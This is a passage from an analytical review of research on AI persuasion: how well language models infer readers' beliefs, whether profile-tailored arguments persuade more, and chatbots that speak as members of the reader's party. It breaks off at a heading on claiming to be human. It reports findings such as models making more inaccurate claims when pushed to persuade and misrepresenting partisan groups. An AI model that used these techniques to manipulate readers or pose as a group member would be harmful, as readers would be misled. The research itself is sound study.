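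This makes it unlikely that trust in a like-minded debater explains most of the 80% match rate in Politics debates. Prior agreement is a more likely explanation, since most voters on the site kept their original stance and voted for the side they already agreed with. Nobody has rerun the debates with the profiles swapped, so we don't know exactly how much each explanation contributes.

The experiments also concern human speakers, and readers can infer something about what a person wants from their party membership. A chatbot given a party identity has no history of party membership, so the effect of that identity on readers needs separate tests.

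## How well language models infer what a reader believes

To tailor an argument, a writer needs some idea of what the reader already thinks. A language model can guess from facts about a person, such as age, party and religion, whether they would agree with a proposition such as "The death penalty should be legal". If the guess is wrong, the tailored argument may answer objections that the reader doesn't have.

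### Early tests with debate.org profiles

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, tested how well language models infer the beliefs of voters on debate.org. They chose 833 political debates and wrote a clear proposition for each, because users' titles often didn't make clear what Pro and Con stood for. For instance, "A Debate On The Electoral College" became "The electoral college should remain unchanged." They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are all now long out of date.

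In the first task, each model read a debate without any profiles and said which side had made the more convincing arguments, or called it a tie. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of voters in 60.50% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.69%). Llama 2 did so in 24.91%, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random.

The other two tasks covered 751 votes in debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. The models received a voter's demographic details and predicted which side the voter had agreed with before the debate. They then received the text of the debate as well and predicted which side the voter agreed with afterwards. Crowdworkers answered the same questions.

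| Predictor | Side before the debate | Side after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| Single language models | 41.4–42.8% | 39.0–44.4% |
| Language models combined | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Classifier trained on voters' answers | 58.3% or 55.3% | – |

The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 58.25% in its text but 55.34% in its results table. Both figures are far above the language models' accuracy.

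The models matched the crowdworkers, but neither did well. One crowdworker reasoned that being a Democrat, and to a lesser extent white and female, goes with being pro-LGBTQ, which is a sensible generalisation but wrong about many individuals. Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. Rescala and colleagues give no majority baseline for these two tasks, and if 45% of voters held the most common view, always guessing that view would have beaten every single model.

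The classifier's higher score shows that the profiles contained information the models failed to use. The classifier had learned from other voters how traits and positions on the big issues correlated with votes on each topic. Adding those positions to the models' prompts barely helped, even though the debates were about three of the same issues. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 42.70% to 42.46% when the prompt didn't ask it to reason first, and rose from 43.30% to 45.03% when it did.

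Rescala and colleagues treat the after-debate task as a test of whether a model can tell which arguments would appeal to a particular person. It is a weak test because most voters on the site kept their original stance, so a model could do well by predicting that stance and ignoring the debate. GPT-4 scored 42.82% without the debate and 44.38% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

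### Group labels and earlier opinions

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) compared profiles that describe who someone is with profiles that describe what else they think. They used 119,118 distinct belief statements from 5,775 debate.org users. A typical statement was "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax." They gave the models the oldest 80% of each user's statements as background and asked them to predict whether the user agreed or disagreed with the rest. They removed background statements that closely resembled a test statement so that a model could not copy the answer.

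The table shows the average accuracy of nine models. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information about the user | All topics | Politics | Religion | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 47.8% |
| Demographics | 56.7% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Earlier stances | 57.0% | 57.1% | 62.8% | 54.1% |
| Both | 58.1% | 58.8% | 66.0% | 52.7% |

"Demographics" here includes the political and religious ideology listed on a user's profile, so the politics and religion columns largely show how well a group label predicts a user's beliefs. In politics, the label and the other demographic details raised accuracy by less than seven points. Users' earlier stances helped about as much in politics and more in sports, where party is presumably a poor predictor of which team someone thinks is best.

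The comparison probably understates how much earlier stances help predict a user's beliefs. The stances came from whatever issues the user had voted on, relevant or not. In one sample prompt, the model had to predict whether a user thought God was necessary to explain the universe, and one of the four clues was the user's opinion on whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers. The models were also small, and the better ones gained more from earlier stances than from demographics.

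These modest results are compatible with Durmus and Cardie's finding that users' positions on the big issues predicted their political ideology with 92% accuracy, because predicting a label from many opinions is much easier than predicting one opinion from a label. Suppose that 65% of conservatives and 35% of liberals support each of 25 policies, and that people's answers are otherwise unrelated. Guessing a conservative voter's view of any one policy from her ideology would be right 65% of the time, while guessing her ideology from the majority of her 25 answers would be right 94% of the time.

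A language model may not need readers to state their political affiliation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o infer whether 3,511 debate.org users had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats from the arguments they posted. Its F1 score was 0.750 using political debates and 0.685 using debates on all other topics, where guessing would score about 0.5. Debates about religion alone gave 0.742, nearly as high as political ones. On Reddit, the score was 0.829 using comments in political forums and 0.799 using comments in other forums, but these users had all been active and well received in a partisan forum, so their politics may have been unusually easy to detect. Words associated with confident predictions included "abortion" and "tax", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

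Mistakes in the two steps add up. If a system identifies a voter's ideology correctly 75% of the time in the example above, it will predict her view of a given policy correctly 57.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). A system could make fewer of these mistakes by tailoring only when it is fairly sure. Lee and colleagues found F1 scores above 0.8 on the texts where GPT-4o reported the most confidence.

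### What newer models gain from knowing more

Better models have not made demographics much more informative. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Claude then predicted each person's answers from different kinds of information. The researchers withheld the answer to each question Claude was predicting and removed questions that overlapped with others or with the interview.

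| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not answer perfectly consistently, so 79.5% is a more realistic upper limit on accuracy than 100%. Models given demographics closed about 5% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and reaching that limit, while models given both the interview and the survey closed about 67%. Even with a random fifth of the interview, accuracy was 67.1%. Some of this is closer to reading than to inference, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten.

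Demographic prompts also led Claude to exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their politics. The average correlation between participants' attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the answers Claude predicted from demographics, and 0.38 when Claude had the interview and survey answers. A system that knows only that a reader is conservative is therefore likely to write identity-matched arguments for a more typical conservative than the actual reader.

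Extra information does not always help this much. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) predicted the answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. GPT-5.4 was right 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background details, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the earlier answers most closely related to the questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Peng and colleagues found an even smaller gain across 164 outcomes, from 74.6% accuracy with demographics alone to 74.8% with a full description of each person.

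The difference is most likely due to how relevant the known opinions were. Jia and colleagues used answers to one-off surveys to predict answers about subjects such as health, personality and leisure, and a person's opinion on one subject may be little help in predicting their opinion on another. Answers were also harder to predict when a question had many possible answers. A system can therefore learn much more from a person's known opinions than from a group label, but mainly when those opinions are relevant to the issue.

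### Why a predicted stance does not pick the argument

Even a perfect prediction of someone's stance would not solve the main problem of tailoring. In a hypothetical example, two residents oppose a new nuclear power station, one because of the cost and the other because of the waste. The figures show how far each argument would move each resident towards support on a ten-point scale.

| | Argument that costs are falling | Argument that waste storage is safe |
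|---|---|---|
| Resident worried about cost | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Resident worried about waste | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A model that knows only that two residents oppose a proposal has no basis for giving them different arguments. To tailor well, it must predict how much each argument would change each person's mind. Tailoring is useful only if different arguments work best on the two residents.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, describe a gap between recalling what a typical partisan believes and simulating how that partisan responds to new information. Their evidence comes from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters received balanced briefings on five policy areas. Afterwards, participants' hostility towards the opposing party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Five language models played participants with the same demographic profiles and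 read the same briefings. Hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1. It fell too far with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, by 1.04 to 1.42 points, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

The comparison isn't exact, because the human participants also had structured discussions. But a control test gives a stronger reason to distrust the simulated changes. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both lowered hostility by 0.75 points, so at least some of the change had nothing to do with the arguments.

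In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers then had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, try to reproduce each person's responses.

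None of the models could predict the spread of people's starting opinions from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, and they predicted too few strong views. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no clear bias in predicting the final one, although they were wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Much of the improvement must come from the starting opinion itself, since many people didn't change their minds.

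The models failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared the models' rankings with people's using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. The models gave much the same ranking whoever they were simulating, while people disagreed with one another. Some of that disagreement may have been arbitrary, and therefore impossible to predict, since each person ranked the comments only once.

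Demographics and personality also had little to do with how people's opinions changed in the experiment, so even a model that made full use of those profiles might have gained little from them. However, the topics were not strongly partisan, and knowing someone's party might be more useful on an issue such as immigration.

Models seem to have particular trouble identifying which readers are undecided, an obvious target for persuasion. Most of the models that Pohl and colleagues tested predicted neutral opinions too often. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that training models on individuals' known opinions generally improved predictions for Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters, but that neutral stances remained hard to predict.

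Models may be better at predicting which message works on average than whom it works on. Park and colleagues also had Claude simulate their participants in five published experiments, on questions such as how a person's apparent intentions affect blame. Even when Claude had the participants' interviews and survey answers, the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. But experiments with larger effects on people also tended to have larger simulated effects, with a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are too few to establish a general rule. A model that can predict average effects could choose a strong argument without knowing anything about the reader.

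## When AI tailors an argument to the reader

A model that predicts individuals poorly might still write better arguments when it has a profile of the reader, since some of its guesses will be right and the wrong ones may do little harm. The larger experiments that test this directly find that a model is only slightly more persuasive with a profile than without one. The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from comparing an AI that tailored its arguments with people who did not.

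### The comparison that isolates tailoring

To measure what tailoring adds, a researcher has to keep everything else the same. One model argues for the same position to two randomly assigned groups. The researcher puts each reader's profile in the prompt for one group and leaves it out for the other. Then

effect of tailoring = attitude shift with the profile − attitude shift without it

If a study compares an AI that tailors its arguments with a human who doesn't, it can't separate the effect of tailoring from other differences between the AI and the human. The table gives invented attitude shifts on a 100-point scale.

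| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Language model | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The tailored model beats the untailored human by 3.5 points, but tailoring accounts for only 0.5 of those points. The model would still lead by 3 points without any information about its readers.

Some experiments add a group that receives messages tailored to the wrong profile. If those messages persuade as well as correctly tailored ones, the match itself doesn't matter, and any benefit must come from some other change in how the model writes when it has a profile.

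Studies of tailored arguments can be misleading if they have no untailored group for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot always tailored its political arguments to participants' stated preferences. An analysis afterwards identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that got untailored replies, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

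Advertising research has the same gap. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose personality-tailored AI ads over human ones 51.1% of the time. In a second study, the figure was 59.1% for AI ads built on general principles, such as authority and scarcity. Neither study compared a tailored AI ad with an untailored one, so the results don't show whether general appeals work better than tailored ones.

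### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 online debates with 900 people in the United States. Each participant debated a question such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" with either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned sides at random, so some people argued for positions they didn't hold. The debaters had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

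In half of the debates, one side was also given the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was prompted to use these details to make its arguments more convincing to that person.

The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent without a profile.

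| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81% rise in odds is not an 81% rise in probability. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people end up on the opponent's side after debating a human without a profile:

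1. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.
2. Tailored GPT-4 multiplies them by 1.812, which gives about 0.78.
3. The new probability is 0.78 / (1 + 0.78), or about 44%.

The probability rises by 14 percentage points, a little under half of its original value. The same multiplier would produce a different increase if the starting probability were different.

| After debating a human without a profile | After debating GPT-4 with a profile |
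|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 64.4% |
| 80% | 87.9% |

The estimate is also imprecise. With the ends of the 95% range, the 30% in the example could become anything from 35% to 53%.

Salvi and colleagues also report that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 / 2.812 is 0.644. If half of the comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 32% of all comparisons and less persuasive in 18%.

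Later papers have misread both figures. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) describe an "81.7% higher chance" of increasing agreement, treating odds as probability. Their number comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants. Meguellati and colleagues say that GPT-4 outpersuaded humans in about two-thirds of trials, but don't mention the ties.

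Neither figure measures tailoring alone. The rise in odds has two parts:

1.812 = 1.219 × 1.487

The first factor is GPT-4's advantage over a human when neither had a profile. The second is what the profile added to GPT-4, a rise of 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this second effect was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives P = 0.07, with a 95% range from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from tailoring and with none. In the correction, they urge caution about crediting the whole advantage to personalisation.

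After debating, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for, unless their opponent was tailored GPT-4. Part of tailored GPT-4's advantage in this debate format may therefore have come from preventing people from persuading themselves. Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used the profiles better than humans did, but the human debaters had no additional time to read a profile and work out how to use it.

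*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point.

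The estimates behind this average varied widely, and chance would not explain about 76% of the variation, so AI probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. A statistical model that included the AI system, the subject and the form of conversation accounted for most of the differences, but with only 12 estimates it could easily have fitted noise. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation, so the meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring works.

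### Political messages written from a profile

An earlier experiment had all the comparison groups needed to isolate the effect of tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested messages of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on 8,587 people in the United States. For the tailored messages, GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and was told to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit the reader without mentioning these facts. Other participants got a message based on incorrect facts, an untailored message or no message.

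The table shows the attitude shift in percentage points, compared with people who saw no message.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Untailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

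Untailored messages did better on average than correctly tailored ones, but the difference was within the margin of error (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% range for tailoring's effect of about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large average benefit is unlikely. On China and NATO, tailoring significantly reduced persuasion. Giving GPT-4 more facts also made no clear difference, adding 0.13 points per fact (P = 0.20).

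Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or it may have captured a group's average view but applied it to every member, which would produce stereotyped messages. The third explanation is plausible because Claude tended to exaggerate how closely opinions follow politics when it had only demographics.

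Other experiments from the same period found a benefit from tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small advantage for political ads tailored to personality. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

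The type of profile may explain some of the disagreement. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to someone's demographics shouldn't help if those traits mean little to the person, and that personality or moral values are a better basis. For example, a 50-year-old Methodist accountant may not think about tariffs as a Methodist or as an accountant. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result, which came from testing one model with one way of prompting it, does not rule out that AI tailoring can work.

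### A larger test, with the reader's own reasons

The strongest evidence on tailoring comes from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade people on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also varied the model's size, training and instructions to compare tailoring with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

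They tried three kinds of tailoring:

- The prompt included the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it.
- Before the experiment, the model trained on earlier conversations that came with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political details.
- A second model used the same kinds of information to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

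These methods gave the model more than a group label. For example, someone who opposed a nuclear power station could say whether cost or waste was the reason. Even so, tailoring added an average of only 0.43 percentage points (95% range 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point attitude shift measured without it. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

The conversation format may have reduced the benefit of a profile, because people can tell an untailored model why they disagree and it can respond to their reasons. The comparison therefore measures the value of having information about the person in advance, rather than the full value of responding to an individual. Conversations were more persuasive than single 200-word messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the participant, though a conversation also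 has room for more arguments.

An average benefit of 0.43 points is consistent with the debate experiment. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to distinguish a small benefit from none, and their range includes both.

### When a match is wrong or gets in the way

Tailoring can also do harm, so its average effect is smaller than its effect when it works. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with short appeals for cancer charities. People and GPT-4.5 wrote posts for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

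The wrongly tailored posts were badly wrong. An older, religious, conservative man, for example, would see posts written for a young, non-religious, liberal woman.

In the first study, with 658 participants, wrong tailoring reduced donations, and correct tailoring did no better than a generic post. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post.

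That gain may not have come from the AI posts, since the averages include human ones. Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from the first study but recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between AI and human posts, so the experiment does not show which posts produced the gain. Readers in the second study separately rated the persuasiveness of the AI posts on a scale from 1 to 7. Correctly tailored posts scored about the same as generic ones (4.93 and 4.94), while wrongly tailored posts scored lower (4.55).

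The penalty matters most when a system has to guess who the reader is. Suppose a correct match adds 0.4 points to the attitude shift and a wrong one costs 3 points. These are close to the average benefit in the UK experiments and the gap between untailored and wrongly tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's study. If p is the share of correct matches, tailoring breaks even when

0.4 × p = 3 × (1 − p)

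This gives a p of about 88%, so a system that correctly identified readers' politics three-quarters of the time would persuade less by tailoring to everyone than by tailoring to no one. The 88% is only an illustration, because the two numbers behind it come from different settings. A slightly wrong profile would also probably reduce persuasion less than a completely wrong one.

Even correct information about the reader can hinder persuasion. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people in the UK read about an invented city where experts recommended a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some participants it added analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them so. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version included praise and emojis.

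The neutral assistant without analogies lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either analogies or warmth reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither. Analogies and warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

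Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument, since they made the replies about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Openly mentioning a person's background may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. Neither explanation is certain, and the harm from analogies alone was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the replies' length and readability.

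The experiment tested a narrow kind of tailoring in which only the presentation of the reasons changed. A model that chose different reasons for an engineer and a nurse might do better. Salvi and colleagues suspect GPT-4 used its profiles this way, since its writing style was much the same with and without them.

Conclusions can also depend on what researchers measure. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5. They rated it more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect. Like a points verdict on debate.org, a high rating from someone who already agreed isn't evidence that their attitude shifted.

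A newer form of tailoring uses signals from the reader's body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it received these measurements, and in 26% when it didn't. This is a much larger difference than demographic profiles have produced, but the sample was tiny. When the chatbot received the measurements, it also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and it asked fewer questions. The change in style may therefore have mattered more than the data. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements would help separate these effects.

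### More information compared with a better fit

In the UK experiments, several other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. The table shows how much each one added to the attitude shift, in percentage points.

| Change | Added attitude shift | Attitude shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, developers' own chat models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
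| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 8.6 |

The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method is a form of post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to OpenAI's post-training.

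Post-training sometimes beat tailoring only slightly. Choosing among replies added 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 points, close to the benefit of tailoring, for models that developers had already trained extensively.

Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tested. It beat a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.29 points, while the next best strategy beat that instruction by 1.37. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the audience's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. This is one of the clearest results against fitting an argument to identity, because reframing is a standard technique for persuading people across political divides.

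The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims also tended to persuade more, with each additional claim associated with a rise of 0.30 points. Tailoring had an effect about as large as the rise associated with one or two more claims. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion.

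This is weaker evidence than a direct test of information would be. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the topic. Still, the number of claims and the attitude shift rose together both when the researchers changed the instructions and when they changed the training, so information is the most likely explanation.

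When told to use facts and evidence, the models gave more information, but a smaller share of their claims was accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Attitudes would shift by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which almost 30%, or six to seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

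The false claims don't seem to have caused the additional persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real evidence. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no additional advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that could make as many claims, all of them accurate, might therefore be just as persuasive. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may come closer to doing this.

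## When AI speaks as a member of the reader's group

A language model can also claim to share the reader's party, religion or job, which is the closest AI counterpart of speaker match. The most direct test is *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot's party changed how people saw the two parties but did not detectably change people's own opinions.

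### A chatbot with a party

Kim and colleagues recruited 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025. Each participant chose an important political issue, such as the economy, immigration or abortion, and explained their position in a few sentences. GPT-4.1 condensed the explanation into one statement, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

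Participants then talked to a chatbot, also GPT-4.1, for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot either the participant's party or the other one, and randomly told it to agree or disagree with the participant. Its opening message stated its party and whether it agreed, as in "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I disagree with you."

The table compares three versions of the chatbot with the fourth, which spoke as a member of the participant's party and agreed with them. The figures are points on 100-point scales, and asterisks mark differences unlikely to be due to chance. "Perceived distance" is the gap between the participant's rating of the statement and the rating they expected from members of a party.

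| Measure | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees | Other party, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards own party | −2.3* | −1.0* | −0.7 |
| Warmth towards other party | +0.9 | +4.3* | +2.3* |
| Perceived distance from own party | +5.4* | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Perceived distance from other party | −2.2* | −11.3* | −1.4 |
| Strength of own position | −1.4 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

Only the last row measures persuasion on the issue. The best test of speaker match in that row compares the two chatbots that disagreed with the participant, because they differed in party. If sharing a party made a speaker more persuasive, the own-party chatbot should have weakened participants' positions more than the other one did.

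The own-party chatbot weakened them by 1.37 points, compared with 0.71 for the other party's chatbot, and neither figure is clearly different from zero (the standard errors are 0.85 and 0.84). Kim and colleagues did not test the 0.66-point gap between the two chatbots, but the groups were about the same size, so its standard error is probably also around 0.84. The 95% range for the gap therefore runs from about 1 point in favour of the other party's chatbot to 2.3 points in favour of the own-party one. A large advantage for speaker match is unlikely in this setting, but the experiment could easily have missed one as small as the 0.43 points that tailoring added in the UK experiments.

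An exploratory analysis hints that chatbots have a modest advantage when they share the reader's party. On topics other than the economy, disagreement from the own-party chatbot weakened people's positions by 2.8 points, which was statistically significant, while disagreement from the other party's chatbot weakened them by 1.3 points, which was not. On the economy, neither chatbot had much effect. The 1.5-point gap could still be due to chance, and testing enough subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect.

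At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again. By then most of the differences had gone, but people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party, by 3.9 points.

### How hard the chatbot tried

This was a mild test of persuasion because the prompt told the chatbot to "maintain respect" and many participants did not notice that it disagreed. When the chatbot disagreed, only 54% of participants with an own-party chatbot said it had mostly disagreed, compared with 63% of those with an other-party chatbot. Among participants who did notice, the own-party chatbot weakened positions by 1.8 points and the other-party chatbot by 1.1, about the same gap as before. That comparison is less reliable because people who notice disagreement may differ from those who don't.

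The prompt also instructed the disagreeing chatbots to correct people's tendency to overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other, rather than to change their minds on the issue. That instruction may account for some of the change in perceived distance, but it cannot explain the biggest change, which came from an other-party chatbot that agreed and whose prompt did not need to create disagreement.

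Participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it spoke for "many" Democrats or Republicans without claiming to be one. When its opinion didn't fit the party it spoke for, they tended to rate it as a poor representative. This may be why the own-party chatbot gained so little from disagreeing, whereas presidents were most persuasive when they departed from their party's line. An account presented as human, with an invented history, might be more believable.

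Agreement affected people's satisfaction with the conversation more than party did. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with a chatbot from their own party was 0.80 points lower when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. When the chatbot agreed, satisfaction was only 0.28 points lower if it was from the other party than if it was from their own. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users would have more reason to make it agree with them than to make it share their party.

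Chatbots can also misrepresent the group they speak for. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people talk to GPT-4o playing a typical member of the other party. On a 1-to-5 scale of environmental attitudes as a consumer, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic chatbot scored too high, at 4.58 compared with 4.15 for real Democrats. Readers may not notice when a chatbot caricatures the other party, but they could notice if it made the same mistake while posing as a member of their own.

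Even these imperfect representatives made people like the other party more. In one experiment, Democrats who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 17 for those who chatted about cats and dogs or played a video game. In a later experiment, most of the gain faded within a week. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot's group affected how people felt about that group, which is different from whether they accepted the chatbot's arguments.

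### Claiming to be human

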